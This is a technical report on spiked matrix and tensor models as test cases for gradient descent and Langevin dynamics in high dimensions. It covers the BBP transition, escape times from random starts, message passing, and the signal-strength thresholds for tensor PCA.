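# Spiked matrix and tensor models as tests of gradient descent in high dimensions

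## Planted-signal models and why they are used

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking many small steps from some starting point, each in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Engineers use it to train neural networks by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the network fits its data. When a loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no dip except the lowest one), descent has nowhere to get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex. They contain saddles, where the slope is zero but the function still falls in some directions, and they may contain local minima much worse than the best one. Either could stop the descent, yet in practice it often reaches a good solution, and why it does so is still largely an open question.

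One popular explanation for the success of gradient descent is that there are no bad minima. Mathematicians have proved this for several problems, including matrix completion with plentiful data and little noise, and some very large neural networks. In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) accept the proofs but point out that descent also finds good minima under conditions very far from those the proofs assume. The absence of bad minima therefore explains only part of the success.

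Inferring an algorithm's behavior from the landscape is also unreliable in the other direction. Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, note that bad minima may do no harm if their basins of attraction (the sets of starting points from which descent runs into them) are small. Even a landscape with no bad minima can delay descent for a very long time, because in many dimensions the slope may give little information about which direction to take across nearly all of the space. Settling these questions requires following the path that descent takes.

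The best solution is rarely known for a real neural network, so theorists study a problem whose answer they already have. They pick a direction, hide it in Gaussian noise, and run the algorithm without giving it the direction. They measure progress by the overlap between the current estimate and the planted direction. Because the noise has the same distribution in every direction, the distribution of the loss, its slope and its curvature at any given point depends on the point only through this overlap. The analysis is still difficult because the algorithm's path depends on the same noise that shapes the loss, so the points along it are not typical points.

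### The spiked matrix and the spiked tensor

Let v be a vector of length 1 in N dimensions, with N large. This is the spike. The spiked matrix is

Y = θ v vᵀ + W,

where W is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. Its entries are independent apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and variance 1/N (2/N on the diagonal). The number θ is the signal-to-noise ratio. With this scaling the eigenvalues of W stay in a bounded interval as N grows, so a θ of ordinary size competes with them on equal terms, and at one particular θ, the BBP transition, the top eigenvector starts to align with the spike.

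A tensor of order k is an array with k indices instead of two. Write v^(⊗k) for the tensor whose entries are all the products of k coordinates of v. The spiked tensor, for k of at least 3, is

Y = λ √N v^(⊗k) + G,

where G has independent standard Gaussian entries and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the convention of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA*, and of Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*. (Das and Schramm average the noise over the order of the indices. That makes single entries less noisy but leaves the loss defined below unchanged.) "Tensor PCA", for principal component analysis, is the usual name for the task of recovering v from Y. When k is even, v and −v produce the same tensor, so an algorithm can recover the spike only up to its sign.

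A typical coordinate of v has size N^(−1/2), so for k = 3 the signal adds only about λ/N to each entry. With N = 1,000 and λ = 10, that is 0.01, against noise of size 1. A single entry is therefore useless for recovering v, but the tensor has a billion entries, and an algorithm's success depends on how well it combines them.

The word "spiked" comes from statistics. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, studied data with about as many variables as observations. One example was a set of 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each a spectrum at 256 points, in which three components had clearly larger variances than the rest. Johnstone modelled such data with a "spiked" covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal one except for a few larger ones. Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, extended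 the idea to tensors to study how far computing power limits what a statistician can learn. Physicists already knew the noise part of this model as the spherical p-spin model (their p is the k used here). It is a spin glass, an idealised disordered magnet, whose energy is a random polynomial on a sphere. Crisanti, Horner and Sommers (1993), in *The spherical p-spin interaction spin-glass model*, were among those who studied it, and researchers now apply physicists' spin-glass methods to the planted problem.

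### The loss on the sphere

Maximum likelihood selects the candidate that makes the observed data most probable. For Gaussian noise, this is the candidate whose noiseless tensor is closest to Y in squared distance. For a candidate x, that distance is ‖Y − c x^(⊗k)‖², where c sets the signal strength. Expanding it gives three terms: ‖Y‖², which does not depend on x; a term that depends only on the length of x; and −2c⟨Y, x^(⊗k)⟩, where the angle brackets denote the sum of entrywise products. If x has a fixed length, only the last term varies, so maximum likelihood amounts to maximising ⟨Y, x^(⊗k)⟩ over a sphere.

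It is convenient to give the sphere the radius √N and to define the overlap as m = ⟨x, v⟩/√N, which runs from −1 to 1. After rescaling, and with a minus sign so that lower is better, the loss is

L(x) = −N^(−(k−1)/2) ⟨Y, x^(⊗k)⟩ = −Nλ m^k + (noise at x).

At any single point, the noise term is Gaussian with variance N, so its typical size is √N, which is small compared with a signal of depth Nλ. But the sphere contains an enormous number of nearly unrelated points, and at some of them the noise is much deeper than √N. For k = 3, the deepest point lies at about −1.66N, based on the values Montanari and Richard computed for pure noise tensors. Signal and noise are therefore of the same order when λ is a constant that doesn't depend on N.

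For k = 2, the minimiser is the top eigenvector of the matrix, which standard software finds quickly. For k of at least 3, exact minimisation is NP-hard, so no fast method is thought to work for every tensor. This result concerns worst-case tensors and, as Das and Schramm remark, has little bearing on random ones. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out in *Passed & Spurious* that in high-dimensional noise, averaging over all plausible candidates generally gives a smaller error than the minimiser does. Researchers still use the maximum-likelihood loss in these models because it is the closest analogue of what people minimise in machine learning.

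### Gradient flow, Langevin dynamics and the places where they can stop

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it follows

dx/dt = −∇L(x),

where ∇ means the gradient along the sphere: the ordinary gradient minus its component along x, so that x keeps its length. Taking the limit removes the step size from the problem, along with any trouble that large steps might cause.

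Langevin dynamics adds random kicks to the flow. In the form that Ben Arous and colleagues use,

dX = −β ∇L(X) dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion on the sphere and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the point wanders at random and ignores the loss. As β grows the kicks matter less, and gradient flow is the limit of infinite β. If the process runs long enough to reach equilibrium, it visits each point with a frequency proportional to e^(−βL), though in a rugged landscape "long enough" can mean a time exponential in N. Authors differ over the unit of time and over a factor of two in β. Neither affects how times and signal strengths grow with N.

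A stationary point is a point where the gradient along the sphere is zero, so gradient flow that starts there stays there. Stationary points are classified by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives along the sphere. At a local minimum (leaving aside directions of zero curvature), every eigenvalue is positive and the loss rises in every direction. At a saddle, some eigenvalues are negative and some positive, so a small nudge can restart the descent.

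In the literature, a "spurious" minimum can mean either a local minimum whose loss is well above the lowest or one that carries little information about the planted signal. A minimum can be spurious in the second sense but not the first, since one made almost entirely of noise may have nearly as low a loss as the best one. This report follows Sarao Mannelli and colleagues in using the second meaning, so a spurious minimum here is a local minimum with little or no overlap with the spike.

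### Why a random start contains almost no information

A starting point x drawn uniformly from the sphere typically has an overlap of order N^(−1/2) with the spike v. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) gives a short argument for this. If the coordinate axes are rotated so that v points along the first one, the overlap is m = x₁/√N. The squares of the N coordinates of x add up to N, and by symmetry the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1 and m² averages 1/N.

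With N = 10,000, a random starting point typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the spike, and an overlap of 0.1 would be a fluctuation of ten standard deviations. The band of points with overlap of order N^(−1/2) is called the equator, by analogy with a globe whose pole is the spike. In high dimensions this band covers nearly all of the sphere, unlike the equatorial belt of an ordinary globe.

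The equator is also where the signal is weakest. Remove the noise from the loss and only −Nλ m^k remains. Under gradient flow the overlap then obeys

dm/dt = kλ m^(k−1) (1 − m²).

The factor 1 − m² comes from the geometry of the sphere, where the overlap cannot grow further once x points along v. The factor m^(k−1) comes from differentiating m^k. For k = 1 it would equal one, and the signal would push steadily from any starting point. For every k of at least 2 it vanishes at m = 0, so zero overlap is a stationary value even without noise. A random start is close to zero overlap, though not exactly at it. At N = 10,000 and m = 0.01, the push on the overlap is about 0.02λ for k = 2, 0.0003λ for k = 3 and 0.000004λ for k = 4.

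When k = 2, the push toward the signal is proportional to the overlap m, so even a tiny overlap grows exponentially from the start. When k is at least 3, the push shrinks faster than m as m approaches zero, so early growth is very slow.

The parity of k also matters a little. If k is even, a start with negative overlap drifts towards −v, which is an equally good answer. If k is odd, the signal raises a negative overlap only to zero, where it stalls. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore state their results for starts on the hemisphere with positive overlap, where a random start lands half the time.

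The full dynamics contain two further forces. One is the gradient of the noise part of the loss, which changes as the point moves. The other comes from the random motion in Langevin dynamics, which pushes the point back towards the equator because most of the sphere's area is there.

### Three questions about recovery

Two standards of success are common. An algorithm achieves weak recovery if its overlap with the spike stays above some positive constant as N grows, and strong recovery if the overlap tends to one. For even k, the absolute value of the overlap is used. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio some error always remains, so strong recovery is a sensible goal only when the ratio grows with N. The starting point also matters. A cold start is random and independent of the spike, whereas a warm start already has a useful overlap with it, perhaps from another algorithm.

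One question is whether v can be recovered at all, even with unlimited computing time. If the noise is strong enough, the data do not determine v to any accuracy, and even an exhaustive search over the whole sphere would fail. For the models here, information-theoretic theorems show that recovery is possible below a threshold noise level and impossible above it.

A separate question is whether any algorithm can recover the signal fast, meaning in time that grows like a power of N. Searching the whole sphere takes exponential time, which is too slow. One working algorithm is enough to prove that fast recovery is possible, but present methods cannot prove that it is impossible. Das and Schramm survey the partial evidence for impossibility, which consists of theorems that large families of algorithms fail, such as all those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, and reductions showing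 that success here would also solve other problems believed to be hard. The claim that fast algorithms fail on the hard side of tensor PCA's algorithmic threshold is therefore a conjecture.

Gradient descent is one fast algorithm among many, and at each moment it uses only the slope at the current point. Tensor unfolding, by contrast, rearranges the entire tensor into a large matrix and computes the leading singular vector, so every entry contributes at once. Gradient descent may well fail where unfolding succeeds, and such a failure would not show that the problem itself is hard. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that Langevin dynamics and gradient flow succeed from a random start when the signal is strong enough. Their theorem on failure covers only starting distributions that depend on the noise, but they conjecture that failure also occurs from a uniformly random start at a fixed temperature.

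Much confusion about "hard" landscapes comes from conflating these questions. Whether a landscape has many spurious minima is directly relevant only to gradient descent, and as noted above, it does not determine whether descent succeeds.

### What the Kac-Rice formula counts

The Kac-Rice formula gives the expected number of stationary points of a random function. The idea is simplest in one dimension. Suppose f is a random function on an interval and we want the number of places where it crosses zero. Integrate δ(f(x)) over the interval, where δ is an infinitely narrow peak of area one. Each crossing then contributes something, but a steep crossing contributes less than a shallow one, because f spends less of the interval near zero. Multiplying by the steepness |f′(x)| corrects for this exactly, and every crossing contributes one. Taking the average over the randomness gives

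expected number of zeros = ∫ (probability density of f(x) at 0) × (average of |f′(x)| given that f(x) = 0) dx.

For the stationary points of a loss, the gradient replaces f and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |f′|. One can restrict the count to points with a given loss value and overlap, or to minima.

In most problems nobody can evaluate the resulting integral, but Ros lists three properties that make it feasible for spiked tensors. The noise is Gaussian, so means and covariances determine everything. The noise also has no preferred direction, so the integrand depends on the point only through height and overlap. Finally, in high dimensions the Hessian behaves like a Gaussian random matrix plus a constant shift and one extra direction due to the signal. This is a spiked matrix, so known results about spiked matrices apply to the curvature of the tensor landscape.

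These numbers are usually exponential in N, so researchers report the complexity, which is the logarithm of the number divided by N. The expected number can differ greatly from the typical one. Suppose a landscape has e^N minima with probability e^(−N/2) and none otherwise. The average is then e^(N/2), although almost every landscape has no minima. The logarithm of the average (the "annealed" complexity) is therefore only an upper bound on the typical value (the "quenched" complexity). The quenched complexity is harder to calculate, and physicists use the replica method, which is not rigorous. For the spiked tensor at zero overlap, the two coincide, according to a quenched calculation that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite. Neither complexity measures basins of attraction or how long a descent takes.

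### Approximate message passing as a benchmark

Approximate message passing, or AMP, is an iterative algorithm, and it is easiest to understand from a simpler one. In power iteration one takes the current estimate, multiplies the tensor by it along all indices but one, and rescales the vector that comes out to serve as the next estimate. Montanari and Richard write out what a single step does to a fixed estimate with overlap m. The output is the spike times √k λ m^(k−1), plus a Gaussian noise vector of length about one. After rescaling, the new overlap is

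m′ = a/√(1 + a²), with a = √k λ m^(k−1).

This formula holds when the estimate is independent of the noise. From the second step on, the estimate depends on the noise because it was computed from the same noisy tensor. At each step, AMP subtracts a multiple of the previous estimate, chosen to cancel the effect of this dependence. With this correction, the recursion for m holds at every step in the limit of large N. Such a recursion is called state evolution. It is rigorous, and it reduces the analysis of an algorithm in N dimensions to iterating a function of one variable.

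AMP is a popular benchmark for gradient methods because it is fast and theorists know exactly how well it performs. It is not a very demanding benchmark for the tensor alone, where Montanari and Richard found that AMP behaves much like power iteration and that both are weaker than unfolding. Zero overlap is also a fixed point of the recursion, for the same reason as in gradient flow. AMP is a stronger benchmark when the algorithm observes a spiked matrix and a spiked tensor built from the same v, as in several of the later results.

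### Converting between normalisations

Nearly every group of authors scales these models differently, and the same symbol often stands for different things. Some fix the signal and vary the noise. *Passed & Spurious* uses noise variances Δ₂ and Δₖ for the matrix and the tensor, and *Community Detection in Hypergraphs, Spiked Tensor Models, and Sum-of-Squares* (2017) uses a noise level σ. Others give the spike a norm of √N. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (2019) does this, so its λ is far smaller than the λ used here for the same problem.

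In every case, λ is the signal term of ⟨Y, x^(⊗k)⟩ at overlap one, divided by √N times the standard deviation of the noise term. For a matrix, this ratio is θ/√2, so θ = √2 λ when k = 2.

| Source | Observation as written there | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues; Das and Schramm | λ√N v^(⊗k) + noise of variance 1 (before any averaging over the order of the indices), v of length 1 | λ unchanged |
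| Montanari and Richard | β v^(⊗k) + noise of variance 1/(N(k−1)!), v of length 1 | λ = β/√k |
| Ros, matrix | (r/N) v vᵀ + noise of variance σ²/N, v of length √N | θ = r/σ |
| Ros, tensor | (r/N^(k−1)) v^(⊗k) + noise of variance σ²/N^(k−1), v of length √N | λ = r/(σ√(k!)) |
| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues | fixed signal, noise of variance Δ₂ (matrix) and Δₖ (tensor) | θ = 1/√Δ₂, λ = 1/√(kΔₖ) |
| *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* | ℓ v^(⊗k) + noise of variance 1, v of length √N (ℓ is the source's λ) | λ = ℓ N^((k−1)/2)/√(k!) |
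| *Community Detection in Hypergraphs, Spiked Tensor Models, and Sum-of-Squares* | v^(⊗4) + σ × noise of variance 1, v of length √N | λ = N^(3/2)/σ |
| M independent tensors | each with ratio λ | one tensor with ratio λ√M |

The first row gives the variance of independent entries. Das and Schramm then average over the order of the indices, which reduces the variance to 1/k! for entries whose indices all differ and leaves λ unchanged. The other rows with symmetric noise give the variance of entries of the symmetric tensor or matrix whose indices all differ.

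The last row connects the model to data sets. Averaging M independent observations of the same spike leaves the signal unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M, so M tensors are equivalent to one tensor with λ multiplied by √M. A signal-to-noise ratio that grows with N is therefore less artificial for a sample than it may seem for a single measurement. If each observation has a ratio of order one, then N^(2α) observations together have a ratio of order N^α.

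## One spike in a matrix

When k = 2 the spike is hidden in a matrix, and theorists can write down the whole path of gradient flow. A convenient form of the loss is

L(x) = −½ xᵀYx,

with x on the sphere of radius √N. This is the loss defined earlier divided by √2, and for gradient flow the factor changes only the unit of time. The model is useful because its exact solution shows how long a random start takes to find the spike, and where a common method for analysing high-dimensional dynamics breaks down.

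### Every stationary point is an eigenvector

The gradient along the sphere is zero exactly when Yx is a multiple of x, that is, when x is an eigenvector of Y. Let μ₁ > μ₂ > … > μ_N be the eigenvalues of Y and u₁, …, u_N the corresponding unit eigenvectors. The stationary points are then the 2N vectors ±√N uᵢ, whatever the noise.

The loss at ±√N uᵢ is −Nμᵢ/2, and its curvature in the direction of another eigenvector uⱼ is μᵢ − μⱼ. The loss therefore falls towards every eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue, so each of these two points has i − 1 downhill directions. Only the top pair, ±√N u₁, has none, so these points are the minima. The bottom pair, ±√N u_N, are maxima, and the pairs in between are saddles.

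*Rank-One Matrix Estimation* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) applies a general theorem about such landscapes to this model. The theorem guarantees that gradient descent with small enough steps almost surely reaches a minimum from a random start. It does not establish how long this takes or whether the minimum is useful. The minimum's usefulness depends on how closely u₁ aligns with the spike v.

### The BBP transition

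Without a spike, the eigenvalues of W fill the interval from −2 to 2 with density √(4 − s²)/(2π), the semicircle law. Adding θvvᵀ hardly changes this bulk, but it can push one eigenvalue out of it. To find out when, define

g(z) = the average of 1/(z − s) over the semicircle, for z above 2.

A number z outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of Y when θ vᵀ(z − W)⁻¹v = 1. Because v has no special relation to the eigenvectors of W, the quantity vᵀ(z − W)⁻¹v is close to g(z) for large N, and the condition becomes g(z) = 1/θ. For the semicircle, g satisfies z = g + 1/g and falls from 1 at z = 2 towards 0 as z grows. The equation therefore has a solution only if θ is greater than 1, and the solution is z = θ + 1/θ. The matching eigenvector is proportional to (μ₁ − W)⁻¹v, and normalising it gives a squared overlap with v of −1/(θ²g′(μ₁)), which works out as 1 − 1/θ². In the limit of large N:

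- for θ ≤ 1, μ₁ = 2 and ⟨u₁, v⟩² = 0;
- for θ > 1, μ₁ = θ + 1/θ and ⟨u₁, v⟩² = 1 − 1/θ².

The BBP transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who characterised it for covariance matrices. Physicists had studied it earlier with the replica method, according to *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023). Several spikes can produce several outliers. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) follows a BBP transition in the Hessian of a loss during gradient descent.

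At θ = 2 the outlier sits at 2.5, which is 0.5 above the edge of the bulk, and the squared overlap is 0.75, so the overlap is about 0.87. With N = 10⁶ the outlier varies by about 0.001 from one noise matrix to the next. The transition is sharp only for infinite N. At finite N, as Ros explains, it happens gradually over a range of θ about N^(−1/3) wide, or 0.01 for N = 10⁶.

If v is equally likely to be any direction, no method can distinguish Y from pure noise when θ is below 1. The top eigenvector therefore starts to carry information at the same θ where recovery becomes possible in principle, so the matrix model has no range of θ where recovery is possible but hard. There are no spurious minima when θ is above 1, but when θ is below 1 the two global minima are spurious in the sense used here, because their overlap with the spike vanishes.

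### Solving gradient flow

Let aᵢ be the overlap of x with the eigenvector uᵢ, so that the squares of the aᵢ add up to 1. In these coordinates gradient flow is

daᵢ/dt = (μᵢ − h) aᵢ, where h = Σⱼ μⱼaⱼ².

The number h keeps x on the sphere. It couples all the coordinates, but it is the same for each of them and drops out of their ratios. The ratio aᵢ/a₁ simply decays as e^(−(μ₁ − μᵢ)t), and so

a₁(t)² = a₁(0)² / Σⱼ aⱼ(0)² e^(−2(μ₁ − μⱼ)t).

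From a random start every aⱼ(0)² is about 1/N. Setting them all equal gives

a₁(t)² = 1/(1 + S(t)), with S(t) = Σ e^(−2(μ₁ − μⱼ)t) over all j from 2 to N.

At the start S is about N and the top eigenvector has no advantage over any other. The flow has escaped the equator once S falls to about 1, when half of the squared length lies along u₁. Let g₁₂ = μ₁ − μ₂ be the spectral gap, which for θ above 1 is close to θ + 1/θ − 2 = (θ − 1)²/θ. No term in S exceeds e^(−2g₁₂t), so S is at most N e^(−2g₁₂t), and this bound reaches 1 at

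t = log N / (2g₁₂).

This is the escape time to leading order. For θ = 2 and N = 10⁶, the gap is 0.5 and log N is 13.8, so the formula gives about 14.

The bound treats every eigenvalue as if it were at the edge of the bulk. Most are much lower and their terms die out sooner. Averaging over the semicircle, with the Bessel function that Bodin and Macris use for the purpose, gives

S(t) ≈ N e^(−2g₁₂t) / (4√(2π) t^(3/2)),

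and for θ = 2 this falls to 1 at about t = 8.3. The correction grows only like log log N, so it becomes negligible relative to log N in the limit, but at realistic sizes it is large. The table gives values for N = 10⁶.

| θ | Outlier μ₁ | Squared overlap of u₁ with the spike | Escape time, leading order | Escape time with the bulk correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 | 760 | about 200 |
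| 1.5 | 2.167 | 0.56 | 41 | 21 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

These times also vary between runs, because a₁(0) is random. About one start in twelve has an initial overlap with u₁ less than a tenth of the typical size. At θ = 2, such a start escapes roughly four units of time later than a typical one.

Noise causes most of the delay. Without it, the overlap would grow at rate θ, and at θ = 2 the flow would escape at about t = 3.5. With noise, directions near the edge of the bulk grow almost as fast as the top eigenvector, so x moves towards u₁ only at the difference between their rates, which is 0.5 instead of 2. The escape time grows logarithmically with N because the overlap starts at order N^(−1/2) and has to reach order one. The saddles delay the flow only briefly, since even at the lowest saddle, ±u₂, the downhill curvature towards u₁ equals the gap,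 which does not shrink as N grows.

The loss is a poor guide to this progress because its curve nearly flattens before most of the overlap with the spike appears. From a random start, the loss divided by N begins near 0, and the bulk directions alone lower it to about −1 + 3/(8t). At θ = 2 its final value is −1.25. By t = 5 it has already fallen to about −0.93, three quarters of the way, but the overlap is only about 0.11. The overlap then rises to about 0.61 at t = 8.3 and 0.86 at t = 12.

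Once x is close to u₁, the remaining excess loss decays exponentially at a rate of twice the gap. This follows from an exact formula for the loss over time, which *Finite-size relaxational dynamics of a spike random matrix spherical model* (de Freitas Pimenta and Stariolo, 2023) uses to study finite matrices. Below the transition there is no outlier, and the gap shrinks to order N^(−2/3). Reaching the minimum then takes a time of order N^(2/3), roughly 10,000 units for a million dimensions, and the minimum is uninformative.

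### Why the limiting equations need a warm start

Theorists often study high-dimensional dynamics by fixing a time t and letting N go to infinity. In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and a few deterministic equations describe quantities such as the loss and the overlap. For a random start in the matrix model, this method gives the wrong answer about recovery.

The exact solution shows why. Before escape, the overlap with the spike is of order

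N^(−1/2) t^(3/4) e^(g₁₂t).

At any fixed t this goes to zero as N grows, so in the limiting equations the overlap starts at zero and stays there, however strong the signal. If N is fixed and t grows, the overlap tends to √(1 − 1/θ²) in absolute value. Ros stresses that the two limits do not commute. The escape happens at a time of order log N, which exceeds any fixed t once N is large enough.

The prediction of permanent failure is thus an artefact, and it is misleading because log N is small in practice. Raising N from a million to a trillion moves the escape time at θ = 2 from 8.3 to only about 21. The limiting equations give useful results only from a warm start, meaning an initial overlap m₀ that does not shrink with N, so theorists assume one.

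Bodin and Macris solve this warm-start problem completely. They take a starting point chosen without reference to the noise and prove that, for each fixed t, the overlap converges to an explicit function of time as N grows. The noise need not be Gaussian, as long as its entries have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. In the notation used here the formula is

m(t) = m₀A(t) / √(m₀²A(2t) + (1 − m₀²)B(2t)).

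The function B(t) = I₁(2t)/t, where I₁ is a modified Bessel function, is the average of e^(st) over the semicircle. The function A(t) is the large-N value of vᵀe^(tY)v:

A(t) = e^((θ + 1/θ)t) [1 − (1/θ) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(θ + 1/θ)u) I₁(2u)/u du].

For θ above 1 the bracket falls from 1 to 1 − 1/θ², and the overlap tends to √(1 − 1/θ²) for every positive m₀. If m₀ = 0, the formula gives zero at all times.

The formula also shows that the overlap can rise above its final value and then fall back. At θ = 2, a quarter of the squared length of the spike v lies in the bulk directions rather than along the top eigenvector u₁. A warm start contains a small copy of this bulk part, so x can be closer to v than u₁ is. The flow gradually removes the bulk part because it lowers the loss less than u₁ does. At late times the excess over the final overlap decays like t^(−3/2)e^(−g₁₂t).

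Bodin and Macris suggest stopping early to take advantage of the peak. With θ = 2 and m₀ = 0.5, their formula gives a peak of about 0.876 shortly before t = 2, compared with a final value of 0.866, so stopping early gains little. It helps more when the signal is weak, because the overlap initially rises at rate θm₀(1 − m₀²) for any θ, even below the transition, where it eventually falls back to zero. At θ = 1, it decays slowly, as (2/(πt))^(1/4), and is still about 0.5 at t = 10.

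A cold start doesn't get this benefit because its bulk coordinates have random signs relative to the spike's, so their contributions to the overlap nearly cancel. By the time the overlap is sizeable, almost all of it comes from u₁, and the overlap rises to its final value without a noticeable peak.

### Adding temperature

In the same unit of time as the gradient flow above, Langevin dynamics is

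dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(2/β) dB.

The random kicks keep the bulk coordinates from decaying to zero. In equilibrium at inverse temperature β, each bulk direction uⱼ contributes on average a share 1/(Nβ(μ₁ − μⱼ)) of the squared length. These shares add up to g(μ₁)/β = 1/(βθ), and the rest lies along u₁. With α = βθ, the squared overlap with u₁ is therefore 1 − 1/α if α is above 1, and the squared overlap with the spike is (1 − 1/α)(1 − 1/θ²). If α is below 1, a typical equilibrium point has vanishing overlap with the spike, however large θ is.

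Liang, Sen and Sur (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Langevin Dynamics in Spiked Matrix Models*, prove a closely related formula for a process that is free to leave the sphere. A restoring force proportional to the average squared coordinate stops it from running away, and the kicks add variance D per unit time to each coordinate. They derive the limiting equations for this process, a simple case of the CHSCK equations, and solve them at long times. From a warm start, the squared overlap with the spike tends to

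(1 − D/(2(θ² + 1))) (1 − 1/θ²)

when θ is above 1 and D is below 2(θ² + 1). For larger D it tends to zero, and the initial overlap is lost. At θ = 2 the critical value is D = 10, and at D = 2 the squared overlap is 0.6, compared with 0.75 without kicks. The formula has the same explanation as before. With this restoring force the average squared coordinate settles at θ + 1/θ, of which the kicks maintain D/(2θ) in the bulk.

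The limit does not depend on the size of the initial overlap, as long as the overlap is positive. Liang and colleagues let N go to infinity before t, so a vanishing initial overlap stays at zero in their theorem too. They say that their approach does not seem suited to a random start.

### Langevin dynamics from a cold start

*Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models* (Gheissari, Grant and Yu, 2026) treats the random start directly. Its theorems hold for a large constant θ, whereas earlier theorems for positive temperature needed θ to grow as a power of N. The paper studies the mixing time on the sphere, which is how long the process takes to get close enough to its equilibrium distribution that the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most ¼.

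For α above 1 and θ large enough, the process mixes in a time of order log N from a uniformly random start, but takes a time exponential in N from the worst possible start. From the random start, its overlap with the spike also reaches the equilibrium value in a time of order log N.

Worst-case mixing is slow because the loss is the same at x and −x. In equilibrium the process is equally likely to be near u₁ or −u₁, and points in between are exponentially rare, so a process that starts near u₁ takes a long time to cross the equator. A uniform start avoids this problem because half of all runs go to each side from the beginning. The slow crossing doesn't affect recovery of the spike, since v and −v produce the same matrix. Langevin dynamics recovers the spike in logarithmic time, although its worst-case mixing time would suggest that it fails.

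The proof of fast mixing follows a₁, the overlap with the top eigenvector. Apart from a correction of order 1/N, its average rate of change is

(μ₁ − h − 1/β) a₁,

where h is the same quantity as in gradient flow and 1/β is the pull of the kicks back towards the equator. If the bracket stays positive near the equator, a₁ grows exponentially. The kicks also move a₁ by about N^(−1/2) within one unit of time, so the process escapes even from a point exactly on the equator, where the a₁ of gradient flow would remain zero forever. Growth from N^(−1/2) to order one takes a time of order log N. The process then enters a cap around u₁ or −u₁ where the loss is curved enough, with help from the curvature of the sphere, to guarantee that it mixes within the cap in another time of order log N.

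Gheissari and colleagues also find the exact exponential rate of the slow crossing. The worst-case mixing time grows as e^(ΔN), where for α between 1 and θ

Δ = α/2 − (α − 1)²/(4θ²) − ½ log α − ½.

A different expression applies when α is greater than θ. At α = 2 and θ = 10, Δ is about 0.15. With N = 1,000, the crossing takes a time of order e^151, whereas log N is about 7.

Fast mixing from a uniform start requires

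α > θ²(θ + 1)² / (θ − 1)⁴.

The theorem on mixing from a uniform start applies if θ exceeds both 4 and 1 + 24/(α − 1). The exact condition is θ above about 8.9 at α = 2, and α above 36 at θ = 2. This condition comes from the method of proof, which requires the drift to carry the process into the well-curved cap. For α below 1, the process mixes in a time of order log N from every start but does not find the spike. This is proved only for α < θ²/(1 + θ)², which at θ = 2 means α below 4/9. Mixing from the worst start is exponentially slow whenever both θ and α are above 1. For θ = 2 and α between 1 and 36, the theorems therefore establish the slow crossing between u₁ and −u₁, but not how fast the process mixes from a uniform start.

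## One spike in a tensor

In the matrix model, the dynamics find the spike from a random start in a time of order log N once θ is above 1. For a tensor of order k ≥ 3, the only proofs that gradient flow and Langevin dynamics succeed from a random start require a signal-to-noise ratio that grows as a power of N. The tensor case is harder because the pull of the spike scales as λm^(k−1), which is close to zero at a random start unless λ is large.

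### Three drifts

Let L₀ be the noise part of the loss. Under Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature β, the overlap follows

dm/dt = βkλ m^(k−1)(1 − m²) − m − (β/√N)⟨v, ∇L₀(X)⟩,

plus random fluctuations of order N^(−1/2) per unit of time. Ben Arous and colleagues built their analysis on this equation, and Das and Schramm call its three terms the signal drift, the entropic drift and the disorder drift. The entropic drift −m is the average pull of the random kicks towards the equator. The disorder drift is the push of the noise gradient along the spike, and it can have either sign.

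Leave the disorder drift aside for a moment. Near the equator the signal drift exceeds the entropic drift when

βkλ m^(k−2) > 1.

For k = 2 this condition does not depend on the overlap, so the same constant λ is enough for every starting point. For k ≥ 3 the overlap grows at an accelerating rate if it starts above the critical value (βkλ)^(−1/(k−2)), and decays if it starts below. At a fixed temperature, a starting point with overlap m₀ therefore escapes if λm₀^(k−2) is at least of order one. A random starting point has m₀ of order N^(−1/2), so escape requires λ of order N^((k−2)/2).

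Gradient flow has no kicks, so it has no entropic drift, but the disorder drift leads to the same scale for λ. At a point chosen independently of the noise, the disorder drift is Gaussian with standard deviation √k N^(−1/2). The signal drift at a random start is this large only when λ is about N^((k−2)/2)/√k.

### A million dimensions

Three signal strengths matter for the tensor model: the information limit, below which no method can recover the spike; the algorithmic threshold, above which polynomial-time methods such as tensor unfolding can recover it; and the cold-start scale just derived. The table gives their sizes for N = 10⁶, ignoring constant factors in the last two rows. The last column uses the equivalence between one tensor of ratio λ and λ² independent tensors of ratio 1.

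| | Growth with N | λ for k = 3 | λ for k = 4 | Tensors of ratio 1 needed, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information limit | constant | about 1.2 | order 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Algorithmic threshold | N^((k−2)/4) | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cold-start scale | N^((k−2)/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

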